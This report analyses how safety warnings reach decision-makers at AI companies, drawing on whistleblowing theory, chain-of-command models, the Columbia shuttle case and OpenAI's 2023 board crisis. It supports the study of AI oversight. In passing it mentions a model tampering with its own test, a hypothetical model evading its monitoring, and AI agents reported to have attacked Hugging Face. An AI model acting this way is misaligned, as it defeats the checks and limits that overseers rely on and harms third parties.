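# Internal reports, whistleblowing and leaks as information channels in AI companies

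## What counts as an internal report, an external report and a leak

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The person at such a company who first sees a safety failure seldom decides whether to keep training a model, let staff use it or release it. For example, an engineer might notice that a model has tampered with its own test, or a contractor might find that the filter against questions about weapons stops working in one language. Neither can stop the model's training, use or release, so the information has to reach someone who can.

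In an internal report, a member of the organisation takes a concern about a risk or wrongdoing to someone inside it who could act. An external report raises the same kind of concern with a regulator, legislator or other outside body with authority to act. A leak is confidential information that someone passes outside the organisation without authorisation, usually to a journalist. In whistleblowing, which overlaps with all three, a current or former member of an organisation discloses conduct to someone who may be able to stop it, because they believe the conduct is wrongful or dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts whistleblower protections among the main ways to learn more about AI models than their developers choose to disclose.

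### Who decides on training, internal use and release

Each company's safety framework is a published set of rules on which model capabilities require which tests, safeguards or pauses. Anthropic issued the first version of its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company set levels of capability, attached protections to each, and promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on such frameworks. Anthropic's promises have changed. In a 2026 version of the policy, the company promises to delay as needed when it is in the lead, meaning that it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close.

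The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards while developing it. A warning about a Critical model is therefore urgent long before anyone plans a launch.

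Under the same framework, a Safety Advisory Group reads the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and may decide without them, so the group cannot, in OpenAI's word, "filibuster". A committee of the board can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Some details may have changed since, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from that November, still includes both the advisory group and the board committee.

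At Anthropic, in-house specialists draft a Risk Report on the company's models. Under the company's policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, learn of the decision afterwards. Their explicit approval is needed only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other developers already create.

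Below these formal steps, research leads make many smaller choices during a training run, such as which test to repeat and which odd result to set aside. In both companies, the people closest to the evidence draft or recommend, and the chief executive decides. An evaluator can therefore normally raise a concern with senior staff through the test report. It is harder when the concern was left out of the report, or when the chief executive has read the report and gone ahead.

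When a model never leaves the company that developed it, employees may be the only people in a position to report that something went wrong. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, defined internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, thought this too narrow, because a company may also use a model it sells to work on its own training code. They count any model that performs "privileged tasks" inside the company, such as doing AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, and the EU's code of practice calls for a description of how a developer uses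 its model. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies which facts about internal deployments a developer must disclose.

### Whistleblowing, clause by clause

The most common definition of whistleblowing comes from the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli. Under the definition in their 1985 paper *Organizational Dissidence*, current or former members of an organisation blow the whistle when they reveal "illegal, immoral or illegitimate" practices that their employer controls, and the person or body they tell might be able to do something about them.

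The term "members" includes people who have resigned and people whose actions the organisation controls, which at an AI company would include many contractors. Near and Miceli add that a whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice. An evaluator who presses for a risky release to be cancelled may therefore be a whistleblower, but the chief executive who cancels it is not. Whistleblowers can be anonymous, and reporting can be part of their job. Near and Miceli mention a Defense Department auditor who was employed to report overcharging. He reported a supplier of aircraft parts and later complained that he had been transferred against his will. A researcher whose job is to look for dangerous capabilities is in much the same position.

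The phrase "illegal, immoral or illegitimate" is open to interpretation. Near and Miceli take their idea of legitimacy from the sociologist Max Weber. An organisation acts legitimately when its members and society accept its authority to do what it does. That acceptance can lapse, as it did for firms that required employees to buy the firm's products, a practice that lost its legitimacy when employees would no longer put up with it. The same idea sets a lower limit on what counts as whistleblowing, since a member who merely suggests improvements to a practice he dislikes is dissenting in some other way. Near and Miceli concede that illegitimacy is subjective, so a sincere whistleblower can be wrong.

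The practice must also be under the employer's control. An OpenAI employee who warns about a Google model is not blowing the whistle on OpenAI. An AI model can also do things that nobody at the company intended. Such behaviour is hardly a practice of the employer, but keeping the model running once the behaviour is known is.

Researchers disagreed most about who must receive a complaint for it to count as whistleblowing. Some of the earlier writers whom Near and Miceli reviewed counted only complaints to outsiders, while others also accepted an internal complaint if it went to someone other than, or in addition to, the immediate superior. Near and Miceli's definition includes both internal and external complaints. They argued that anyone who goes outside the chain of command, the line of superiors through which information goes up and decisions come down, has already challenged the organisation's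 authority, and that everyone beyond the immediate work group is a public of sorts. But they cautioned that internal and external complaints may proceed and end differently, and that nobody had yet studied all the types together. The broader definition seems more useful for AI companies, because a board that hears from an employee can halt a release before a regulator might have done so.

### Recipient, authorisation and power to act

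Near and Miceli's definition identifies whistleblowing but does not distinguish between kinds of disclosure. To tell them apart, it helps to ask who receives the information, whether anyone authorised the disclosure, and whether the recipient can act on it. In the table below, "voice" is organisational researchers' term for speaking up at work with concerns or suggestions.

| | Who receives it | Authorised? | Can the recipient act? |
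|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary voice | Colleagues or a manager | Yes | Sometimes |
| Internal report | Someone inside with power over the matter | Usually | Yes |
| External report | A regulator, a legislator or a similar body | Often by law, even if the employer objects | Yes, within its powers |
| Leak | Usually a journalist | No | Indirectly, by publishing |

The column on authorisation needs a qualification, because permission can come from the law as well as from the company. An employee who sends confidential test results to a regulator may have the law's permission but not the company's. Each statute sets its own terms for the disclosures it protects. If the law permits the disclosure, it makes sense to call it an external report rather than a leak.

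The same concern can move from one row to another when its recipient changes. De Maria (2008), in *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, describes the case of Susan Ray, who reported inside a Canadian hospital that a fellow nurse was dealing inappropriately with psychologically disturbed patients. When her report had no effect, she took the matter to the profession's regulator, the College of Nursing Ontario. An external report or a leak may also reach the same people as an internal report, but indirectly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its duties under California and EU law, lists both escalation by employees and notification from regulators or the press as ways of detecting a safety incident.

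### Hard cases

Suppose an engineer writes, in a chat channel open to all 800 people at the company, that a model has found a way around its monitoring. This is not a leak, because the company set up the channel for its staff. But the message is addressed to no one in particular, and nobody is obliged to answer it. It counts as voice until somebody with power over the model reads it, and then it becomes an internal report. The engineer can make it clearly an internal report from the start by naming the head of the responsible team in the message. If a reader then sends a screenshot to a reporter, the message becomes a leak, and the leaker is that reader rather than the engineer.

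A memo sent to a director over the chief executive's head is an internal report, because directors belong to the organisation. It is also a skip-level report, meaning one that bypasses the immediate superior. Whether it is authorised depends on the company. Anthropic gives staff a choice of recipients for reports that it has broken its own policy, and when the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. A lone director cannot reverse a decision, but can put it before the board. A memo to a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust is harder to classify, but it is closest to an internal report because the trust has a formal role in the company's own decisions. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request outside review of a Risk Report, according to Anthropic (2026). The company also briefs the trust regularly, though an employee's private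 memo is not part of those briefings.

Next, a researcher resigns and publishes an essay arguing that the company is moving too fast. The essay contains only publicly available facts, so it is not a leak. It might still count as whistleblowing under Near and Miceli's definition, if it accuses the company of something immoral and reaches people who could intervene. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes a rival definition that requires "non-public information", which would exclude the essay. De Maria's term public protest, which he distinguishes from whistleblowing, fits better. The essay still provides some evidence, because someone with inside knowledge thought the matter serious enough to resign over, but readers cannot check what that person knew.

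The most important case for AI is a danger that breaks no law. For example, a tester finds that a model gives real help with making a pathogen, the company follows its framework to the letter, and the chief executive accepts the risk. This is not illegal, and it is not clearly illegitimate if legitimacy means acting within accepted authority. The tester can then only argue that going ahead is immoral, which is a personal judgement. The tester doesn't need that argument if the definition of whistleblowing includes dangerous conduct. A concern about a risk is enough for an internal report, though company procedures can be narrower. Anthropic's formal process is for potential noncompliance with its policy. OpenAI also invites concerns about how it implements its framework, which gives the tester slightly more scope to raise the problem.

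Finally, an executive might tell a reporter about a planned product to gauge public reaction. If the chief executive approved the call, the disclosure was authorised and is therefore not a leak, although readers will take it for one. In Washington, this is called a plant. If nobody approved the call, it is a leak, but its purpose is not to stop wrongdoing.

### Why people leak

Stephen Hess, who studied government and the press at the Brookings Institution, sorted leaks by motive in a 1984 book and revisited the list in *On administration leaks* (Hess, 2017). The executive's call to the reporter is an example of what he calls a trial balloon. In a fuller version of the list, reprinted from a later book in Adweek's *Why Do Leakers Leak?*, Hess suspects that people who float a trial balloon usually want the proposal to fail, because opposition is easier to raise than support.

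Hess's other kinds of leak are just as easy to recognise outside government. An ego leak lets the source feel important, as when an engineer hints to a reporter at what the next model can do. In a goodwill leak, the source builds up credit with a reporter for later use. In a policy leak, the source promotes or opposes a proposal, using an inside document to attract attention; Hess includes the Pentagon Papers of 1971 in this category. An animus leak settles a grudge. The whistle-blower leak is the only kind in which the source sets out to correct a perceived wrong, and Hess regards it as a last resort for career officials who feel they cannot do so through regular channels. He adds that whistleblowing and leaking are not synonyms, since some whistleblowers state their case in public. An evaluator who takes a safety problem to the board is not leaking either. Some leaks also expose no wrongdoing,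 as when an engineer gives away a launch date.

Hess based the list on long observation of Washington, not on a count of cases. He thought ego was the most frequent motive, though perhaps not the one behind the major leaks, and acknowledged that other observers disagreed. A policy leak can also be an animus leak, because people who hold grudges against each other tend to divide along policy lines. By 2017, he thought the many leaks against the new Trump administration did not quite fit any of his categories. *Leaks* (Aftergood, 2013) summarises a study by the legal scholar David Pozen, according to which leaders condemn leaking in the abstract but condone it in practice.

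A person's motive for disclosing information matters less to a safety decision than one might expect. If a researcher hands over a damning test result out of spite towards a manager, the result may still be accurate, though the spite is a good reason to ask what the researcher left out.

### What makes a disclosure an information channel

A disclosure can inform a safety decision only if a source who knows something has a route to a recipient who can act or move others to act, and if the decision is still open. The last condition is easy to overlook because a late disclosure can look much like a timely one. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. A warning about behaviour during training may arrive after the training run has finished and still be in time for the review before internal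 deployment. After a public launch, the company can usually restrict access or withdraw the model. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, it can do neither because others will have copied them.

The routes also differ in speed. Anthropic has committed to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model could pose risks of misalignment or automated research significantly beyond those it has already analysed publicly. Staff may be using the model throughout that time, and an employee who sees it misbehave can write to the Responsible Scaling Officer the same day. A regulator who relies on the published analysis may not learn about the model until the 30 days are over.

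## How warnings travel when the chain of command is unclear

Staff at Anthropic can write directly to the Responsible Scaling Officer, but most warnings in any company go first to an immediate manager. An engineer tells a team lead, who may tell the head of research, who may tell the chief executive. Each of them can pass the warning on, withhold it or soften it.

### How hierarchies lose information

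*Inside Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1967) describes how each level of an organisation filters and softens what it sends upwards. This can happen without anyone lying, because a manager who has to condense five reports into one is tempted to leave out whatever will annoy the next person up. Superiors know they are getting an edited version, so they set up duplicate routes, such as two departments that report on the same matter, and routes that bypass the levels in between to reach people several levels below them.

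Gordon Tullock, another economist who wrote about bureaucracy, compared the process to whispering a message down a line of people. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*, he expected errors to grow exponentially with the number of people in the line and with the complexity of the message. A warning about an AI model is often complex because its meaning depends on how the tester set up the test, how often the behaviour recurred and which explanations the tester has ruled out. A one-line summary loses all of that. Orders also lose meaning on the way down. According to an article at Econlib, Downs called this "authority leakage", and the article's author adds "information leakage" for what is lost on the way up.

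A warning that has to pass through several managers may be unlikely to reach the top, even if each manager would probably pass it on. Suppose there are four managers, and each independently passes the warning on with a probability of 0.7. The warning then reaches the top with a probability of 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Adding a direct route that works half the time, independently of the chain, would raise this to 62%, because the warning would fail only if both routes failed, which has a probability of 0.76 × 0.5, or 38%.

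A duplicate route helps much less if it is as long as the original. Two independent chains of four managers deliver the warning 42% of the time, less often than the direct route alone. Softening also compounds along the chain. If each of the four managers reports a problem as 70% as serious as it sounded to them, a problem the engineer rated 10 out of 10 reaches the chief executive as a 2.4. An executive who knows about the softening can scale every report back up, but will overreact to any report that nobody softened.

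### When the routes are not independent

The calculation assumes that each manager's decision is independent of the others. It probably is not, because the managers all see the same warning, and some warnings are more awkward to pass on than others. Suppose half of warnings are easy to pass on and half are awkward, perhaps because they threaten a launch date. Each manager passes on 90% of the easy warnings and 50% of the awkward ones, so the average is still 70%. The direct route works for 80% of the easy warnings and 20% of the awkward ones, so it still works half the time on average.

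| Kind of warning | Passes all four managers | Arrives by the direct route | Arrives by at least one route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66% | 80% | 93% |
| Awkward | 6% | 20% | 25% |
| All | 36% | 50% | 59% |

Three-quarters of the awkward warnings never arrive, although the direct route was meant to get those warnings in particular through. The overall figure of 59% is close to the earlier 62%, so a chief executive who saw only that figure would think the system was working about as well as expected.

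An example can also show how much the overlap between two routes matters without guesses about kinds of warning. Suppose a chain delivers 24% of warnings and a direct route delivers 50%. If the direct route delivers every warning that survives the chain, the two together still deliver only 50%, so the chain adds nothing. If they never deliver the same warning, they deliver 74% together. If they are independent, they deliver 62%. The value of a second route therefore depends on how many of the warnings lost in the chain it delivers, rather than on its overall delivery rate.

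The limit is stricter when all the routes lead to the same person. If that person acts on half the warnings they receive, at most half of all warnings lead to action, however many routes the company adds.

In practice, direct routes around the chain of command are probably far from independent of it. For *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Treviño (2010) interviewed 89 people in four units of a large high-tech firm. When employees explained why speaking up seemed risky or futile, they cited leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate boss. An engineer who is afraid of the team lead may therefore also be afraid of the executive whom a direct route reaches. The study covers one firm and set out to build a theory, so it cannot show how common this is at AI companies.

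A direct route can also make managers less likely to pass warnings up the chain, because each may assume that somebody has already used the direct route, an instance of the bystander effect. If the probability that a manager passes a warning on falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the chain delivers only 13% of warnings, and the two routes together deliver 56% instead of 62%. The direct route is still well worth having in this example. It would stop being worth having only if it rarely worked but managers relied on it anyway.

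### The case for making people follow the chain

Many organisations discourage employees from going over their manager's head, usually on the grounds that senior people would otherwise get too many messages. *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (Friebel and Raith, 2004) offers a different explanation. Managers whose subordinates can talk to the top may fear losing their jobs to one of them, and can reduce that risk by hiring less able people. Requiring everyone to report through their manager protects managers from being replaced this way, so it is safer for them to hire able people.

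In the working-paper version of Friebel and Raith's model (2001), a principal, representing top management, hires a manager, who hires a worker. The manager and the worker can each be good or bad at the job. They carry out a project together, and the principal sees whether it succeeds. If the worker is good and the manager is bad, the worker can try to prove this to the principal, but the proof gets through only with some probability, which measures how open the company is to skip-level reports. The principal then keeps the manager, promotes the worker or hires somebody new. In the main case, the manager keeps the job only if the project succeeds and the principal has received no such proof.

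Suppose, for illustration, that a bad manager's project succeeds 40% of the time with a good worker and 20% of the time with a bad one. If workers cannot reach the principal, hiring a good worker doubles the manager's chance of staying, from 20% to 40%. If a good worker's proof of being better than the manager gets through half the time, that chance falls to 20%, the same as with a bad worker. If the proof always gets through, a manager who hires a good worker is certain to lose the job, and so prefers a bad worker and a 20% chance of staying. Good managers do not have this problem, since no worker can prove to be better than they are.

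Openness therefore exposes bad managers, but it also gives them a reason to hire people who cannot expose them. The best policy may be open, closed or in between. Friebel and Raith prove that a completely closed company does better than a completely open one if top management has no control over the manager's hiring, openness has no other benefits, and the future matters no more than the present.

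The model assumes that the worker is qualified for the manager's job and that the manager has real power over who is hired or trained. It also assumes that pay depends mostly on rank, so losing the post is expensive. Finally, it assumes that the worker can hide evidence but not forge it, and that the evidence shows only which of the two is better.

Friebel and Raith's argument partly fits an AI company. A strong researcher could often do the team lead's job, and a lead may have a large say in hiring. But a nervous lead cannot easily fill the team with weak researchers if several people interview each candidate and a committee decides. The lead also has less to lose if a senior researcher can earn as much as a manager or get a similar job at a competitor. Friebel and Raith's results imply that a company should be more open in both situations.

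The biggest mismatch between Friebel and Raith's model and an AI company is in what the worker reports. In the model, the worker in effect tells the principal, "I am better than my manager." An engineer at an AI company might instead report that an AI system has got around its monitoring. The model includes the benefit of hearing this only as a general gain from open communication, unrelated to catching bad managers. Friebel and Raith do not study where that gain comes from. If it is large enough, open communication is the better choice in the model, and with a dangerous AI system it could be very large. The two messages can overlap, as when an engineer reports that the team lead ignored a failed test.

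An AI company could therefore let employees bypass their manager to raise safety concerns, while keeping complaints about a manager's general ability within the normal chain. It could also reassure managers by offering severance pay. In the model, a large enough payment to a manager who loses the post after a successful project removes the incentive to hire badly. As evidence that managers fear being replaced, Friebel and Raith quote management writers on how bypassed managers react, and cite a survey of 305 firms in which only 9% asked subordinates to appraise their superiors. This evidence is suggestive, but firms may avoid such appraisals for many reasons, and it doesn't show that managers whose subordinates bypass them hire less able people.

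### What takes the place of a formal chain

In Friebel and Raith's model of a company, everyone knows who reports to whom. In a fast-growing AI company, a researcher may have a formal manager, take daily instructions from a project lead and depend on a third person for computing time. If the researcher finds a problem, it is not obvious which of them to tell.

Jo Freeman argued in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* that groups in the women's liberation movement that had rejected formal leadership were still led by informal elites, networks of friends who talked to each other outside meetings. People outside the network could not easily see how decisions were made. In a company led this way, a warning from someone who has lunch with people in the network can reach a decision-maker in an hour, while a contractor with the same warning may not know whom to ask.

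Open discussion alone does not solve this. Catherine Turco's book *The Conversational Firm* describes a technology company where employees could discuss the business openly but executives kept the right to make decisions. An open chat channel at an AI company likewise lets staff criticise a launch without giving them any say in whether it goes ahead.

Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013), in *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, tested whether it matters who hears an employee's ideas. They surveyed 801 employees and their managers in 93 branches of nine North American credit unions (customer-owned banks). Each branch had one manager and 5 to 15 employees. Employees marked on a list which colleagues and managers they spoke up to with ideas for improving the business. About a year later, senior executives rated each branch's performance (mean 4.47, standard deviation 0.97).

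| Who spoke up to whom | Difference in the branch's rating |
|---|---|
| Employees to their own manager | +0.20 for each additional employee |
| Employees of other branches to this manager | +0.12 for each additional employee |
| Employees to one another | −1.57 if every possible pair spoke up, compared with none |
| Employees mainly to one or a few colleagues | −1.51 if fully concentrated, compared with evenly spread |
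| Employees to managers of other branches | −0.03 for each additional link, too small to distinguish from zero |

The two largest figures compare extremes that no real branch is likely to reach, so it is fairer to compare branches that differ by one standard deviation on each measure. On that basis, upward voice goes with a rating about 0.4 points higher, and voice from other branches with one about 0.3 points higher. Talk among colleagues goes with a rating about 0.2 points lower, and talk concentrated on a few colleagues with one about 0.3 points lower. Detert and colleagues call those few colleagues voice hubs, and they are rather like a harmless version of Freeman's elite. They are well liked or competent, so people bring them problems, but they have no more formal power than anyone else.

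The number of different people who spoke up mattered, as did the listener's ability to act, but how often people spoke up made no detectable difference. A manager apparently benefits more from hearing once from each of six employees than from hearing six times from one.

The study cannot prove that talking to colleagues harmed the branches. Employees may turn to each other because their manager does not listen, and a manager who does not listen may run a worse branch for other reasons. Detert and colleagues adjusted for the manager's earlier performance, job satisfaction and how well managers got on with their staff, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out. The link with upward voice also became only marginally significant once they accounted for both friendships and advice-seeking. And the survey asked about ideas for attracting business and pleasing customers, which are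 easier to raise with a boss than a warning that could stop a product. Detert and colleagues wanted to see research in workplaces that depend more on specialist knowledge, where a respected colleague might be able to get something done.

In a separate study in the same paper, 117 managers and professionals described times when they had spoken up. They thought the listener controlled the money or decisions needed to solve the problem in 50% of the cases where they went to their boss, but in only 21% of those where they went to a colleague. Where the order of conversations was clear, people had talked to somebody else before going to their boss in 46% of cases, nearly always to a colleague. They wanted to check that they were right and to work out how to raise the concern. An AI company should want an engineer to ask a colleague whether a strange test result is real, but there is a problem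 if the two agree that it is and neither takes it further.

### The requests for pictures of Columbia

When the space shuttle *Columbia* launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February the shuttle broke apart as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing all seven astronauts. In the days after the launch, engineers and managers had made three requests for the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces what happened to each request.

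The official route for such a request led from the Mission Evaluation Room, which gave engineering support during the flight, to the Mission Management Team under Linda Ham, and then to the Flight Dynamics Officer, who would ask the Defense Department. None of the three requests began that way.

The analysts who examined the launch films noticed the strike on the second day of the flight. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight*, they had never seen such a large piece of debris hit a shuttle so late in its ascent, and none of their cameras had a clear view of the damage. Their chair, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a launch manager at Kennedy Space Center, for pictures from orbit. Hale had learned how to request military images in an earlier job, and he agreed to look into it.

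Meanwhile, engineers from NASA and its contractors had formed a Debris Assessment Team. On 21 January Bob White, a manager at one of the contractors, passed on his engineers' concern to Lambert Austin, a senior NASA manager. Austin phoned a military liaison office to ask what a request for images would involve. The same day, the team asked its NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, to pursue images too. Managers from the official chain had taken little part in the team's work, so Rocha instead emailed Paul Shack, a manager in his own engineering department, to ask if they could "beg" for outside help. This route hurt the request, because the shuttle managers took it for something the engineers would like to have rather than something the flight needed.

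On the morning of 22 January, Hale phoned a Defense Department representative who was not the designated contact. He did not have Ham's permission, though he also tried to get an official request started. The military began to prepare. Austin told Ham about the calls. To find out who wanted the pictures, Ham asked several managers and a flight director whether there was a "requirement" for them. All said they had made no request and knew of no official one. She never asked the Debris Assessment Team, whose engineers were analysing the strike. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it.

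The meaning of the refusal then changed as it was passed down. Shack told Rocha that the shuttle programme was not asking for outside help. The team took this as the final answer to its own request, although Ham had partly been reacting to Hale's phone call. A contractor manager had told the team's other co-chair that the request had to meet a "mandatory need". Most of the engineers could not explain what that meant, and they could hardly prove how badly they needed the pictures without first seeing the damage.

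Rocha wrote an email calling the decision wrong and close to irresponsible. He printed it and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. The next day Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to try through her own department. Rocha declined because he expected the same managers to refuse again. Conte and a colleague mentioned his concern to a flight director anyway. The flight director checked with the department and emailed his staff that he considered it "a dead issue".

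By the time the three requests reached Ham, they had lost the names and reasons of the engineers behind them, and all three depended on her decision. This weakened the case that three requests from different places should have made. NASA's safety office could have been a separate route. One of its managers called two safety officials, including the highest-ranking one in the agency, but he said that he would defer to the shuttle's managers, so this route also depended on the chain of command.

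The refusal also had causes other than the unclear chain of command. Ham doubted that anything could be done about damage in orbit, and she worried about losing time for experiments. Previous shuttles had survived foam strikes. Nobody in the flight's operational chain had the security clearance to know how good military pictures could be, and nobody tried to find out. A properly addressed request might have failed too, but Ham would at least have had to hear why the people who had analysed the strike wanted the pictures before turning them down. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed barriers to the communication of safety information and an informal chain of command that operated outside NASA's rules among the organisational causes of the accident.

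### What OpenAI's directors knew in November 2023

At OpenAI, the complaints reached the board, which had the power to act and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. The board was above Altman in the chain of command but normally relied on him for information about the company, so directors who doubted what he told them had to find another source.

The board had six members. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. During the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Fortune (2026) quoted her as saying that there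 was "no one single cause" for Altman's dismissal. She described a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight.

Much of the rest came from Sutskever. He testified at the trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence and had put together a document at the board's request, according to a Reuters report in Republic World. He also said he had discussed removing Altman with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. In the document, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Fortune reports that Sutskever thought this was damaging trust and productivity at the company.

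Sutskever had already described the document's route in a deposition in October 2025. He sent the 52-page memo only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he was afraid it would leak. He did not send it to Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the discussions go away. Most or all of the screenshots in it had come from Murati. Sutskever said that he had believed what she told him and had not checked some of it with the people involved, and that he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters. Murati said in 2024 that she had never approached the board about Altman, but had given individual directors feedback when they asked for it, and that Altman had already heard all of it from her.

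The directors had heard from two senior executives, but a good part of what one of them reported came from the other. This is another form of the overlap problem. When two routes carry evidence from the same person, the second adds less confirmation than it seems to. The directors therefore had less independent support for the memo than the number of informants suggested. None of this means that the memo was wrong, and the directors also had some evidence from their own dealings with Altman.

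OpenAI's account of Altman's dismissal has a different emphasis. In March 2024 the company published a summary of a review that the law firm WilmerHale had conducted and a new board had accepted. The lawyers found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, but that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the old board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct did not require his removal. Altman said he should have handled a dispute with a former director with "more grace and care". News reports had mentioned a staff letter to the board about a project called Q*, but the letter's role in the dismissal is disputed.

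The review and Toner's account contradict each other less than they seem to. Directors who believe they can't rely on what a chief executive tells them about safety can dismiss him without objecting to any particular product. Such distrust is not the same as a warning that a model was dangerous, and the testimony about the memo concerns Altman's conduct rather than any test result.

The board told the public only that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Employees therefore had to decide whether to back a chief executive they knew without being able to examine the accusations against him. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board brought him back and resigned. Sutskever also signed and, Fortune reports, testified that he was trying to save the company from destruction. Altman was chief executive again within days. The secrecy had kept the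 memo from Altman while the directors decided what to do, but it also meant that almost nobody else at OpenAI had seen the evidence when the directors needed the staff's support.

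## Why people who see a problem stay silent

Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who wanted pictures of *Columbia*'s wing, did not send his email because he did not want to jump the chain of command. He also declined a colleague's help because he expected another refusal. The first reason is about the risks of speaking up, and the second is about whether it would achieve anything.

Let p be the chance that a report changes something, V the value the employee puts on that change, q the chance of retaliation and H the harm retaliation would do to the employee. An employee who weighs only these things speaks up if p × V is greater than q × H, and otherwise stays silent.

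Suppose an engineer values stopping a dangerous release at 100, rates the harm from retaliation at 50 and expects retaliation 30% of the time. The expected harm is 15. If a report has a 20% chance of stopping the release, its expected benefit is 20 and the engineer speaks up. If the chance is only 5%, the expected benefit is 5 and the engineer stays silent. Halving the risk of retaliation would cut the expected harm to 7.5, which still exceeds the benefit. The main reason for this engineer's silence is that reporting seems futile, and the company can change that only by acting on reports and letting staff see that it does. A second engineer also gives the report a 20% chance but expects retaliation half the time. The expected harm is then 25, so this engineer stays silent out of fear, and protection against retaliation would change the decision.

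### The reasons people give

The Ethics Resource Center's *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012) draws on regular surveys of private-sector employees in the United States. In 2011, 45% said they had observed misconduct in the previous year, and 65% of those had reported it. In the centre's 2005 survey, people who had kept quiet could give more than one reason for doing so.

| Reason for not reporting | Share who gave it |
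|---|---|
| No corrective action would follow | 59% |
| Fear of retaliation | 46% |
| Fear that the report would not stay anonymous | 39% |
| Somebody else would report it | 24% |
| Did not know whom to contact | 18% |

The 2011 figures suggest that futility and fear matter about equally, with futility slightly ahead. Among employees who felt they had influence at their company, 76% reported the misconduct they saw, compared with 52% of those who felt they had none, a gap of 24 percentage points. The gap was 23 points between those who could question management without fear (74%) and those who feared retaliation (51%). The two reasons for silence probably overlap, because a manager who punishes critics is unlikely to take their advice.

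The comparison of drawbacks and benefits leaves out duty. A strong sense of duty can lead someone to report misconduct even when the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Of the people who reported misconduct, 99.5% told the Ethics Resource Center that they did so because it was the right thing to do. But about a third of those who saw misconduct said nothing, and many of them presumably also knew what was right.

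### Bad news in software projects

Studies of software projects are more relevant to AI companies than general surveys are, because staff in both have to tell managers when a technical product is not ready. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* summarises more than a decade of studies by information systems researcher Mark Keil and his colleagues. In one study, they examined the records of 56 experienced project managers and found that 60% of the managers' status reports were biased. The bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so more than 40% of all the reports made a project look healthier than it was.

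Several studies suggest that fear keeps people silent. Project managers were more likely to make a report too optimistic if the executive receiving it had power over their careers. They also said they would be less truthful about a project that a senior manager had long championed. Among members of a professional association who were asked about a hypothetical failing project, trust in the supervisor had the strongest effect on their willingness to expose it. One interviewee who had kept reporting problems recalled that his superiors took him to lunch, thanked him and told him they no longer needed him.

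Researchers call this reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect. Its counterpart is the deaf effect, in which executives receive bad news and ignore it. In case studies of failed projects, people had warned decision-makers who could have changed course but did not. In an experiment with 60 students, how credible the person who made a negative report seemed affected whether the students considered the report relevant. A follow-up study found that executives were more likely to ignore people with no official role in reporting bad news. Some auditors, who do have such a role, told the researchers that executives played down their findings too.

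The two effects reinforce each other. An employee who watches an executive brush off a colleague's warning will expect less from the next warning. Adding inspectors does not necessarily stop this. In one study of state government managers who answered to an IT oversight board, some tried to hide the true state of their projects from auditors. The auditors concluded that the staff were incompetent or dishonest and increased their scrutiny, which made the staff more defensive.

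Keil and his colleagues found that employees were less likely to report a possible problem if they felt responsible for it and believed there was enough time to correct it. An engineer whose own change to a training run has gone wrong is in that position, and may sincerely intend to report the problem if the fix fails.

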